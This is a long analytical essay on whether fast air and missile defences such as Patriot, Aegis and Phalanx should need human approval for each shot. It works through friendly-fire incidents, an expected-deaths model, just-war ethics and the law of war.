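If the admiral's staff had needed to approve each shot, their five minutes of silence would have protected both jets, but it would also have blocked a shot at any real missile that arrived in that time. In the earlier illustrative case, a subsonic sea-skimming missile left a person about 73 seconds. A supervisor who needs five minutes is therefore too slow whether the system waits for approval or fires unless someone objects, and the choice only determines who is put at risk.

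### Friendly jets over Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, less than a day after the drone strike on Port Shuaiba. All six aviators ejected safely. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, said in its first statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones.

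Later reports suggested that a fighter jet had shot down the three US F-15Es, though the incident had first sounded like another error by a missile battery. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles. TWZ thought this plausible because a small air-to-air missile would explain both the damage to one of the jets and the survival of all the crews. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that Air & Space Forces Magazine heard a similar account from its own sources. Neither the US nor the Kuwaiti government appears to have published a final finding.

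If a fighter pilot did fire the missiles, a person chose and attacked the wrong targets, so the incident is no evidence against automatic air defence. Until investigators say what the pilot saw, and whether a controller on the ground assigned the targets, it will be unclear whether speed, poor identification or bad instructions led to the mistake.

The same caution applies to an American F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports CENTCOM's preliminary assessment that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", after Iranian drone and missile threats in the area. The pilot is safe, and it is not yet clear whether anything hit the jet.

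### Errors of the machine, the person and the pair

An error is a machine error if the equipment produced false information or failed to work as intended. It is a human error if someone misread correct information, misjudged it or broke a rule. A joint error arises from the interaction between person and machine, for example when a person trusts a display without knowing that the equipment behind it is faulty. Most of the five incidents involved more than one kind of error.

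| Incident | Machine | Person | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | no error in the radar data | reported a climbing aircraft as descending | identification setting did not follow the target; screens did not show the change in altitude |
| Tornado | the aircraft's transponder failed | planners set criteria that were too broad | crew trained to trust a classification that they could not check well |
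| Navy Hornet | Patriot classified a jet as a ballistic missile | unclear | possibly an order to get ready that caused a launch |
| Flight 752 | none needed to explain the error | misaligned the launcher; fired without permission | operator relied on bearings that were wrong |
| Gettysburg | faults in IFF, Link 16 and Aegis software | captain's decision; no timely cease-fire | watch did not know that IFF had failed |

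Some of these entries are debatable. Patriot's computer applied its criteria to the Tornado correctly, and The Cove draws the lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. On that view, the main mistake was human, but people made it long before the engagement and far from the battery, so a review of the crew's last minute would miss it.

The shootdown of Flight 655 is hard to use as an argument for or against automation. People misreported correct radar data, so software that compared successive altitudes might have corrected the error. But Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it tracked. Even with perfect altitude data, a preset rule to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and did not respond to warnings could have led to the same deaths.

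### Why a human decision did not prevent these deaths

Most of these launches required a human decision, but this did not prevent them, partly because the person often had no independent information. The Patriot crew could query the Tornado's transponder, but Patriot's classification already depended partly on the lack of a reply. The Tor operator judged Flight 752 by the same false bearings that had made it look like a threat.

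The value of a second check depends heavily on whether the person has evidence separate from the software's. Suppose software mistakes one in 1,000 friendly aircraft for an attacker, and a person who can examine separate evidence catches 90% of these mistakes. The crew would then fire on one friendly aircraft in 10,000. If the person has no separate evidence in half of the cases and approves all of those, they catch only 45% of the mistakes, and the rate rises to about one in 1,800, even though a person still approves every shot.

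Crews also treated silence as a sign of hostility, as when the airliner did not answer Vincennes and the Tornado did not answer Patriot. Eyer writes that Gettysburg was under orders to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly" during the attack. Such an order protects a ship from an attacker that hides its identity, but it also endangers any aircraft whose transponder is broken or whose pilot is on another frequency. Human approval does little to correct this if the approving officer follows the same order.

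These incidents cannot show how often human judgement prevents firing at the wrong target, because an officer's refusal to fire rarely leads to an inquiry. Gettysburg's crew did not fire at the third jet, for instance, but the published accounts do not explain why. The day before the loss of Flight 655, the crew of another American ship, USS Halsey, warned off a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 without firing at it.

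A supporter of human control could reply that these people decided too quickly, and that slower decisions would have saved lives. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown supports this. Its board found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The board also criticised the doctrine that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting would have been risky if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile, but the board believed that planners had exaggerated how many types of missile the crew needed to fear.

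Waiting would probably have saved Flight 752 as well. The airliner was leaving Tehran, and an operator who held fire until permission came would have seen it fly away. The rules already required the operator to wait, so a longer deadline or another approval rule would have made little difference unless the operator obeyed it or the launcher physically could not fire without a superior's consent.

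Even a pause between the two shots would have given Gettysburg's crew a chance to hear the pilots' call before firing at the second jet. The first jet was about to land on the carrier and would soon have been easy to recognise. The cruiser's officers could not assume they had time to wait for that, because a real cruise missile on the same approach would have hit within about a minute. They could still have checked more in the time they had, which the investigators believed was enough.

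Extra time is least likely to have helped on Vincennes. The aircraft was covering five or six miles a minute, so waiting another minute would have let it close from about nine miles to three or four, where a hostile F-14 could already have attacked. Rogers would still have had an unidentified aircraft and no answer to his calls. A second officer could have read the altitude from a console in the 20 to 30 seconds when the false reports came in. Crowe recommended that a senior officer on the air defence team confirm such reports. He also noted that operating so close to an airfield removed much of the warning time that Aegis's long-range radar normally provides. Commanders could have given Rogers more time by keeping the cruiser farther from the coast.

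## Weighing late fire against wrong fire

Whether requiring human approval or firing automatically leads to fewer deaths depends mostly on how likely a track is to be hostile and how often approval would come too late. A short calculation shows how the two combine.

### Expected deaths per track

Suppose the sensors pick up a track, and the commander has already decided whether the weapon needs approval or fires automatically under preset conditions. The calculation uses seven quantities:

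- p: the chance that the track is hostile
- k: the chance that a timely shot stops an attacker
- d: the chance that, under approval, a shot at an attacker comes too late or the officer wrongly refuses it
- L: the number of deaths if an attack gets through
- F: the number of deaths if the defence hits a harmless object
- a: the share of harmless objects that the weapon fires on automatically
- h: the share of harmless objects that it fires on with approval

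To keep things simple, assume that the automatic weapon fires at every attacker and that every shot at a harmless object hits it. The expected deaths per track are then:

- Automatic fire: p(1 − k)L + (1 − p)aF
- Approval: p(1 − k + kd)L + (1 − p)hF

Some attackers get through even when the shot is on time. Their victims die under either arrangement, so p(1 − k)L drops out of the comparison. Automatic fire costs fewer lives when

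pkdL > (1 − p)(a − h)F

The left side is the number of deaths that approval causes through delay or mistaken refusal. The right side is the number it prevents by stopping shots at harmless objects. The two are equal when

p = (a − h)F / [(a − h)F + kdL]

Suppose k is 0.8, d is 0.2, L is 30, F is 200 and a − h is 0.04, so approval prevents four wrong shots for every 100 harmless tracks. The break-even p is then 8/12.8, or about 0.63. If a shorter window raises d to 0.8, it falls to 8/27.2, or about 0.29. A commander who thinks half the tracks are hostile should therefore keep approval in the first case and give it up in the second.

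These numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem. L lies between the death tolls on Sheffield and Stark, and F lies between the death tolls on Flights 752 and 655, but nobody has published the other values for a real crew.

Both values of d correspond to plausible windows. Suppose decision times average ten seconds with a standard deviation of four, as in the earlier example, and the officer wrongly refuses 13% of attackers, the error rate of the decision tree that Kaza and colleagues gave their volunteers. A window of about 16 seconds then gives a d of 0.2 and a window of seven seconds gives 0.8, so a difference of about nine seconds can be enough to reverse the answer.

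In peacetime traffic, requiring approval leads to far fewer deaths than automatic fire. If p is 0.001, 1,000 tracks include one attacker on average. Even with d at 0.8, automatic fire would save about 19 lives among the protected force, but it would also shoot down about 40 more harmless aircraft, killing about 8,000 people. It would save more lives than it took only if it added fewer than about one wrong shot per 10,000 harmless tracks.

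Other changes to the first example move the break-even point as follows.

| Change | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| The attack would kill 300 people instead of 30 | 0.14 |
| A timely shot stops only 40% of attackers | 0.77 |
| Approval prevents four wrong shots per 1,000 harmless tracks instead of per 100 | 0.14 |
| The harmless object is a jet with two people aboard | 0.016 |

The last row shows the danger of counting only deaths. Suppose that of 100 tracks approaching a carrier, two are missiles and 98 are returning jets. Automatic fire would save about ten lives on the ships and lose about eight in the air, so slightly fewer people would die overall. But it would also destroy four more jets, and few pilots would keep flying from a carrier whose escorts shot down its own aircraft.

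The comparison also requires the true value of p, which a crew may not know. In the earlier calculation about failed identification equipment, officers who trusted the equipment would have thought a silent track 91% likely to be an attacker, when the true figure was 33%. With d at 0.2, automatic fire would be the better choice at 91%, but requiring approval would be better at 33%. A commander who limits automatic fire to silent tracks has to estimate a and h, as well as p, for those tracks alone. Software is more likely to mistake an aircraft for a missile if the aircraft does not reply, so both p and a will be higher for silent tracks than for all traffic.

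### What the model leaves out

The model treats each track separately, but one flaw can affect all of them. Suppose 20 friendly jets return each night and the weapon fires on 5% of harmless aircraft. If its errors are independent, it fires on an average of one jet per night. If the errors instead come from a software fault that makes every friendly jet look like a missile on one night in 20, the average is the same, but the force may lose all 20 jets at once. Having a person approve each shot slows the firing and gives a pilot time to call on the radio. This helps less if that person sees only the faulty display.

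An enemy who learns the conditions for automatic fire can exploit them, for example by flying a drone close behind an airliner or sending cheap decoys to use up the interceptors. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, a philosophical defence of some autonomous weapons, expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage and tactics work against such weapons, and to use human shields. An enemy can also exploit the need for human approval, since a saturation attack pushes d towards 1.

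The model also leaves out escalation. If each wrong shot at a foreign aircraft has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 10,000 people, F rises by 100 expected deaths and the break-even p in the first example rises from 0.63 to 0.71. But a missile that sinks a warship can also start a war. If that risk adds 100 to L as well, the break-even p falls to 0.37, because L more than quadruples while F grows by only half. Escalation therefore favours approval only if wrong fire is considerably more likely to start a war than a successful attack is.

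Leaders may also be more willing to send crews into danger if the crews are safer. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons in general, because fewer casualties make it easier for democratic states to go to war. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect.

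Finally, approval can become a formality. If the officer accepts every recommendation, h equals a, and automatic fire is the better choice at any p above zero. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concern that AI decision aids worsen automation bias and action bias, the tendency to act when waiting would be better. It mainly argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. So if officers accept target recommendations too readily during a planned attack, that is only weak evidence that officers at a missile-warning console do the same. Where approval has become a formality, a commander could try to get officers to scrutinize recommendations again before removing the approval step.

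### Whether soldiers must bear more risk than bystanders

So far the calculation has given every death equal weight. A commander might instead count each bystander death as w deaths in the protected force, which replaces F with wF. In the first example, the break-even p rises from 0.63 to 0.77 if w is 2 and falls to 0.45 if w is 0.5. Philosophers have argued about this weight mostly in discussing ground attacks on armed groups that hide among civilians.

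Asa Kasher, a philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, would limit the risk that soldiers have to take for others. They argue in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016) that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that a democratic state owes its citizens a compelling reason for sending them into danger. They regard the risk that comes with the mission as justified, but call further risk excessive if its purpose is to spare terrorists' neighbours in an area outside the state's effective control, after the army has warned those neighbours and most have left. They reject the charge that they want soldiers to face no risk, and they support warnings and other measures to reduce civilian deaths.

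Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, who defend a traditional view of just war, hold that soldiers must accept some extra risk to protect civilians. If soldiers come under fire from a rooftop, they should try to get close enough to see who is in the building instead of calling in artillery. In a 2009 exchange with Kasher and Yadlin in The New York Review of Books, they argued that warning civilians to leave is not enough, because some are too old or sick to go. They accepted that a state has special obligations to defend its citizens, but said citizenship is irrelevant when soldiers are the ones putting civilians at risk.

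The case for favouring the soldiers is weaker in air defence than in these ground attacks. Kasher and Yadlin say that a state is responsible for everyone in territory it effectively controls, whatever their nationality. By that test, Iran was responsible for the passengers on Flight 752 over Tehran and was not entitled to put its missile crew's safety first. A warship in international waters does not control the airspace in the same way. But Kasher and Yadlin also justify favouring soldiers on the grounds that terrorists deliberately operate among civilians and so bear most of the blame for civilian deaths, and an airliner on its normal route is usually not shielding an attacker.

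Neither side's argument gives a reason to value the lives of friendly aircrew less than those of sailors. The two people in a returning jet are citizens in uniform, like the sailors below, and have accepted the risks of military service to the same extent.

McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but criticizes the arguments on both sides. He denies that the state's duty to its soldiers can entitle them to shift harm to others. He argues that if his mother sent him on a dangerous errand and told him to protect himself at bystanders' expense, her duty to protect him would not give him a right to harm the bystanders.

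McMahan himself gives two simpler reasons. Taking risks is part of a soldier's job, as it is for police officers and firefighters, and killing an innocent person is generally worse than letting one die. If a missile gets through because an officer waited, the enemy kills the crew, whereas if the officer fires on an airliner, the officer's own side kills the passengers. Both reasons make w greater than 1, though McMahan gives no number. He says that people defending themselves or others may harm bystanders as a side effect only if they prevent significantly more harm than they cause.

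McMahan allows defenders more freedom to endanger people who also benefit from the defence. Suppose a government holds 100 civilians and plans to kill 50 of them at random. A rescue that kills five of the 100 raises each person's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, so McMahan thinks the rescuers should prefer it to one that kills five uninvolved people. The residents of a town under missile attack may likewise gain more from a nearby battery than they lose through falling debris, while passengers on a foreign airliner crossing the area gain nothing.

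A captain could object that McMahan's cases involve deaths that the soldiers can foresee, whereas an officer with an unidentified track does not know whether anyone is aboard. A rule against ever risking a bystander's life would forbid air defence altogether. Lazar (2015) accounts for this uncertainty with the principle that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, at the time, that the person was innocent. In the model, w would then rise as p falls. If w were 1 for a certainly hostile track and rose steadily to 2 for a certainly harmless one, the break-even p in the first example would be about 0.69.

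McMahan also accepts that soldiers' lives can take priority if an army needs those soldiers to achieve a just aim, because their survival may prevent more innocent deaths later. For example, if losing a destroyer would leave a port open to the next attack, the expected deaths in the port also belong in L.

### The duty not to expose soldiers needlessly

The philosopher Bradley Strawser starts from the commander's duty to subordinates. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) describes how he used a "principle of unnecessary risk" to defend drones in just wars. Roughly, the principle is that, other things being equal, commanders must not order people to take a lethal risk if a safer way would achieve the same good end. It supports automatic fire wherever requiring human approval adds danger without preventing any harm. If a rocket can reach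 a vehicle in under half a second, a commander who insisted on approval would endanger the crew for no benefit.

Strawser's principle assumes that other things are equal, and they are not if ten seconds of checking puts a crew in more danger but prevents mistaken shots at airliners. The crew's added risk then serves a purpose, and the principle alone does not settle whether that purpose justifies the risk. It still requires the commander to show that the check achieves something. Without such evidence, a commander who keeps the approval step may be risking sailors' lives for the sake of appearances.

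The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) criticises traditional military ethics for treating the protection of soldiers as a concession to military necessity rather than an obligation in its own right. Under the traditional view, soldiers must accept extra risk for civilians up to the point where the mission would fail. The criticism supports giving the crew's deaths full weight in L even when the ship could complete its mission without them.

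Simpson and Müller set a stricter condition than the model's. They would allow an autonomous weapon only if it put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and kept that risk as low as the technology permits. For a single defence whose wrong shots hit only civilian aircraft, this requires a to be smaller than h. In the first example, automatic fire fails that test at every value of p, including 0.9, regardless of how many sailors it saves.

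Simpson and Müller defend the condition by comparing two safety policies. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. The other leaves only 11, by cutting the risk of 19 million people to 1 in 19 million and raising that of the remaining million to 1 in 100,000. Although the second policy saves more lives, they think the million could reasonably object to it, because it makes their risk five times as high for other people's benefit. Airline passengers could make the same objection to a weapon that saved sailors by putting passengers in more danger. They would have no such complaint if the weapon reduced their own risk a little and the sailors' risk a lot.

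Taken literally, the condition would forbid an automatic defence that saved thousands of sailors but raised a passenger's risk by one in a billion. That seems too strict, since people routinely accept small risks from other people's activities. But some of the invented cases above involve dozens of extra airliner shootdowns, and in those cases it is hard to answer the passengers' objection by pointing to the total number of lives saved. A commander can also try to meet the condition in other ways, such as keeping the ship away from air routes whenever the weapon is in automatic mode.

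### Force protection in the law

The law of war has separate rules for the two kinds of harm. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States has signed but not ratified, counts defensive fire as an attack. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule applies, for example, when debris from an intercepted missile may fall on a town.

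When an airliner is shot down by mistake, it is the target of the attack rather than incidental damage from an attack on something else, so the rules on precautions matter more. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. For operations at sea or in the air, the protocol also requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian deaths.

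Lawyers disagree about how far the safety of the attacker's own forces counts. Kasher and Yadlin include a lower risk to soldiers in the military advantage, which would allow more civilian harm. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, points out that proportionality will often rule out the safest way of attacking, so soldiers have to take a more dangerous one. If every such risk were excessive, he argues, the rule would no longer restrain anyone. He admits that "some risk" gives officers no precise guidance, but thinks philosophers cannot provide any.

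The treaty sets no number for "excessive". Walzer told Haaretz (2026) that armies tend to fix a ratio of acceptable casualties. He added that, according to media reports, senior Israeli officers said Israel had changed its ratio during the Gaza war to allow more civilian deaths. A fixed ratio makes decisions quicker and more consistent, but it can make a contested moral judgement look like a technical setting.

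*Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* examines a proposal, associated with Margalit and Walzer, that a commander should judge civilian harm as if the civilians were citizens of the commander's own state. Applied to air defence, the proposal implies that a captain who would wait five more seconds for an airliner from home should wait just as long for a foreign one.

Force protection also affects what counts as feasible. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. An officer with five minutes can try several radio frequencies and ask another ship for its radar picture, while one with 18 seconds may manage only one identification query. The law does not require a check that would almost certainly let a real missile hit the ship. But the duty also falls on those who plan the operation, so lack of time at the end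 is not a sufficient excuse for a commander who could have kept more distance from an airfield.

### Whether a machine may decide to kill

Some critics would reject automatic fire even if it killed fewer people. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, and that a person should make a new decision each time. On this view, the model is flawed whatever numbers are used, because it assigns value to a human decision only if that decision changes the outcome.

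Heller replies that autonomous weapons make no decisions and only carry out targeting rules that people wrote beforehand. On this view, when such a weapon kills, the people who chose the kinds of target have decided to kill. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody made a decision, but it is less convincing against Heyns's demand for a fresh decision, because a person who authorised fire at anything low, fast and silent made no judgement about the particular aircraft that later fitted the description.

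The objection also has less force in air defence. Missiles and drones have nobody aboard, so a weapon that correctly destroys one is not targeting a person. Heyns's concern applies mainly when the target may be a crewed aircraft. A commander who shared it could allow automatic fire at objects too small or too fast to carry people and require human approval for the rest. However, the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that software can misclassify an aircraft.

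Simpson and Müller discuss two related objections. People may feel a particular horror at being killed by a robot, and some philosophers think that killing in war must still express a kind of respect between persons. Simpson and Müller expect both concerns to fade as robots become familiar. They compare robots to artillery, which also kills from far away but which hardly anyone now considers disrespectful. The comparison shows that attitudes can change, but people can also get used to things that are wrong. People have already had decades to get used to missile defence systems, and public objections tend to focus on weapons that hunt people.

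Heller also argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on the result. He cites decades of psychological research to show that no such person exists, least of all in combat, where stress and bias distort judgement. He expects autonomous weapons eventually to comply with the law better than soldiers do. In the model's terms, he is arguing that critics underestimate both h and d, and that better technology will keep reducing a. If a fell below h, automatic fire would lead to fewer deaths at every value of p, because the officer would be slower and make more mistakes.

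The misreported altitude on Vincennes supports Heller's view of people under stress. But the people who write the rules have the same weaknesses. Planners were not under attack when they set the criteria that led Patriot to classify a Tornado as a missile. A commander also cannot use Heller's prediction to find the value of *a* for the weapon on board today.

That value is hard to measure. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug. One patient's hallucinations do not show whether the drug is acceptably safe, because that depends on how often such side effects occur among everyone who takes it. Similarly, neither one wrong shot nor a year without one shows whether a defence is better or worse than its crew. To be 95% confident that a weapon fires on fewer than one harmless track in 10,000, testers would need to run it against about 30,000 independent, realistic harmless tracks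 without a wrong shot.

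## Ways to place the human decision in a fast defence

Commanders have to choose when a person decides whether to fire, and they rarely have a reliable error rate for their weapons. Waiting for a track to appear leaves the person little time to examine it, while deciding beforehand allows plenty of time but no track to examine. Most of the defences described here can work in more than one mode, so the crew's choice of mode matters as much as the hardware.

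### Approving each shot

An officer who approves each shot can see the track's speed, height, course and transponder reply, but the shot must wait for the officer to decide. This took volunteers in the earlier classification experiment 9 to 15 seconds per track. Shots come late when tracks arrive faster than the officer can judge them, and approval does not prevent fire at the wrong target when the officer accepts a mistaken classification.

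The US Army normally operates Patriot in a semi-automatic mode, described in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Software classifies each track, queries its transponder and makes a recommendation, and an operator then decides whether to fire. Patriot also has an automatic mode, but the US Army no longer uses it because of past friendly fire. Other countries with Patriot may have different rules.

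According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, the semi-automatic mode that the army chose is too slow for ballistic missiles. In the earlier example, a crew relying on its own radar had half a minute, which may be enough to approve one shot but not several. Yet Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had also long warned against using the automatic mode on aircraft. Its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where mistaken identity was much less likely.

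The US Navy also keeps human approval on its Aegis ships, although Aegis can carry out the sequence from detection to launch by itself. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a navy commander, describes a deliberate break for a human decision before each engagement. The break is partly in the software and partly a keyed switch that disables the missile launchers. Aegis operators gave Montgomery two reasons for the break. They see the decision to kill as the captain's responsibility, and they do not trust Aegis enough to let it fire alone, partly because they do not fully understand how its rules interact.

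Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous, and imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea attacked by missiles flying at three times the speed of sound. When the crew sound the alarm, less than five seconds remain. But even a sea-skimming missile at that speed would take about 27 seconds to reach the ship from the radar horizon in the earlier example. The imagined crew therefore lost most of their time before the alarm, and Montgomery does not say how much of that time they spent on approval.

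Some supporters of human approval accept that it cannot apply everywhere. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes the five-second minimum for human decisions but would exempt time-critical defensive systems and let commanders waive the rule for other systems.

### Approving a group of tracks

An officer can approve the defence against a whole raid at once, knowing roughly where the tracks came from, how many there are and how they are moving, but without checking each one. This can save a lot of time. According to SIPRI, Russia's S-400 can reportedly engage more than 36 targets at once. Approving 36 tracks at five seconds each would take three minutes, while a single decision about the group might take 15 or 20 seconds.

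A friendly or civilian aircraft may be among the attackers. If each of 20 tracks has a 1% chance of being harmless, there is an 18% chance that at least one is harmless. At 5% per track, the chance is 64%. An officer can reduce this risk by approving as a group only the tracks that radar has followed since they left enemy territory, but must then review the others individually.

Something like group approval went wrong in the Patriot shootdown of the US Navy Hornet. An officer ordered the launchers to ready without realising that this would fire a missile. Hawley explains that commanders had put the launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado because they wanted a second look before any shot. Returning them to ready released a shot at whatever the software had classified as a missile. Radar interference had produced a false track, and the interceptor found no missile and homed in on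 the jet.

### Vetoing a shot

With a veto, the operator sees the same track as an officer who approves shots, but the software fires unless the operator stops it before a deadline. This adds no delay unless the designers include a pause, which holds up every shot, including the urgent ones. A mistaken shot goes ahead if the operator is distracted, unsure or too slow. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator can also abort the interceptor in flight, which gives them a few more seconds to intervene.

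With Phalanx, an officer may have only seconds to veto an engagement. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an upgraded version under automatic control ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9,100 metres and opens fire at about 3,600. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the distance between these points in about 18 seconds, and one at 850 metres per second in about six and a half. Suppose again that officers take ten seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of four. About 98% of them could decide in time about the slower missile, but only 19% about the faster one. More would decide in time if the ship's other radars had already shown them the track.

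Operators also struggle to stay alert. Hawley recalls an army general describing the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are so bad at this kind of supervision that it is often unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. After the 2003 shootdowns, the army began teaching Patriot trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and Hawley argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

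### Setting conditions in advance

Preset authorisation takes no time during the attack because the crew has already written the rules. On an Aegis ship, operators write "doctrine statements", if-then rules about a track's position, movement, identity, transponder reply and type. The US Navy training manual *Fire Control Systems* explains that these rules set automatic actions for targets that meet the conditions. Montgomery adds that crews write them before a deployment, using what they know about likely threats, and should update them when the ship moves to another region.

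A rule might, for example, tell the system to engage anything within 30 km that is heading for the ship, is below 100 metres, is flying faster than 250 metres per second and does not identify itself as friendly. The height limit spares airliners at cruising altitude, but it also lets through a missile that dives from above. The speed limit lets through a Geran-2 drone, which flies at about 51 metres per second. If the crew lowers the speed limit to 50 metres per second to include the drone, the rule also covers helicopters and light aircraft. The person who writes the rule knows what usually flies in the area, but not what will be there during the attack.

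Phalanx applies simpler conditions. According to SIPRI, its software checks whether an object is approaching, is on course to hit the ship and is moving within set speed limits, which the crew can adjust. Guns of this type rarely have equipment to identify friendly aircraft. Air-defence crews in general reduce the risk of firing on civilian and friendly aircraft by entering their flight paths into the system and marking out zones where it is safe to fire. This works only if the aircraft keep to their plans and someone tells the crew when the plans change.

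A commander can also issue a short order that changes when a whole force may fire. Forces News describes NATO's weapon control states, which range from "hold" to "free". Under hold, crews may fire only in self-defence or when ordered. Under free, they may engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly, so an aircraft with a broken transponder is at much greater risk.

Preset conditions are hardest to write when friendly aircraft far outnumber attackers. Montgomery cites a Pentagon review of the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq, when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. If every sortie had passed a battery and one in 10,000 had met the preset conditions for a missile, automatic batteries would still have fired on about four friendly aircraft.

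### Switching on a system that acts alone

With vehicle protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, people decide only whether to switch the system on. In CNAS's paper, Work describes this as the difference between choosing a target and activating a weapon that will choose its own. When making that decision, the vehicle's commander knows whether an attack is likely and whether soldiers or civilians are standing nearby, but knows nothing about the rocket the system may have to stop. The decision adds no delay once a rocket is in the air.

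All 17 vehicle defence systems that SIPRI identified can detect and intercept a threat without human input. Many fire explosives at the incoming rocket, and these explosives can injure people near the vehicle. SIPRI repeats a report that the Trophy system caused no civilian casualties in Gaza in 2014, but that report does not cover soldiers on foot beside the tanks. Published details suggest that Trophy shuts down on an uncrewed vehicle if the link to its operator fails. This protects bystanders from an unsupervised weapon, but an enemy may be able to switch off the vehicle's defence by jamming the link.

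This arrangement also fails when the system is off, as on Stark and Hanit. A system can also be ready without being on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a navy training slide, describes a state in which the captain may allow automatic tracking and engagement, but operators must take further steps before any weapon can fire. A crew in that state can respond quickly, but only after they notice the attack.

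### The usual mode of each weapon

Published sources often describe what a weapon can do rather than how crews use it. General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a product brochure, advertises Phalanx as "completely autonomous" from search to the check after firing. An official US description, GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, also lists these steps as automatic. Neither gives the mode that captains normally choose. SIPRI assumes that guns of this type normally fire unless someone stops them, because they are a ship's last defence.

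The army's counter-rocket gun is a land version of Phalanx. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* reports that Phalanx can fire by itself or under manual command, but this does not establish how soldiers use the gun on land, where a mistake is more likely to hit bystanders. Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, uses software to predict where a rocket will land and assess whether it is worth intercepting. According to SIPRI, whether the operator has to approve an interception or can veto it depends on the threat and the circumstances.

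Octopus is a Ukrainian drone that intercepts Russian drones. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes it as designed to work under preset rules, without approval for each interception. The article argues that requiring approval during a saturation attack can lead to more deaths, but gives no figures from Octopus's use.

The US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, an anti-drone gun system, in July 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* presents it as an example of autonomous weapons already in service, but mentions only that it detects, tracks and aims automatically. A weapon that does all of this can still be semi-autonomous under the US definitions if a person selects the target.

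| Weapon | Usual mode | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot (US Army) | approval | official: Congressional Research Service |
| Aegis | approval; full automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles | navy officer's paper: Montgomery; research institute: SIPRI |
| Phalanx | probably preset conditions with a veto | assumption by SIPRI |
| Counter-rocket gun | not clear | trade press covers only what Phalanx can do |
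| Iron Dome | varies between approval and veto | SIPRI |
| Trophy | acts alone once on | SIPRI |
| Octopus | preset rules, no approval for each interception | opinion article: The Cipher Brief |
| Bullfrog | not clear who approves the shot | legal commentary: JURIST |

### "Human starts the loop"

Some military writers argue that people should concentrate on what happens before the weapon is switched on, instead of trying to control each shot. An article on The Cove calls this "human starts the loop". The article is unsigned, but Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, attributes some of the article's lines to T. X. Hammes, who writes on future warfare.

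Hammes argues that people are too slow to approve or veto a weapon's actions in fast engagements. But no weapon operates without human input, because people design it, set the conditions for its use, place it and activate it. They should therefore focus on these steps, and test the conditions in simulations and exercises. An Aegis ship in the Persian Gulf needs different settings from one far out in the Pacific. Hammes would still require approval where operators have minutes or hours, as in most drone strikes.

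The article describes Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx as already working on this principle. That is true of their automatic modes, but crews do not normally use Patriot or Aegis that way. The US Army has given up Patriot's automatic mode, and the navy usually requires human approval before Aegis fires. A stronger example is the great care Aegis crews take over the settings in automatic mode, because they know they may be too slow to stop a bad shot. The proposal asks every force with such a weapon to take the same care.

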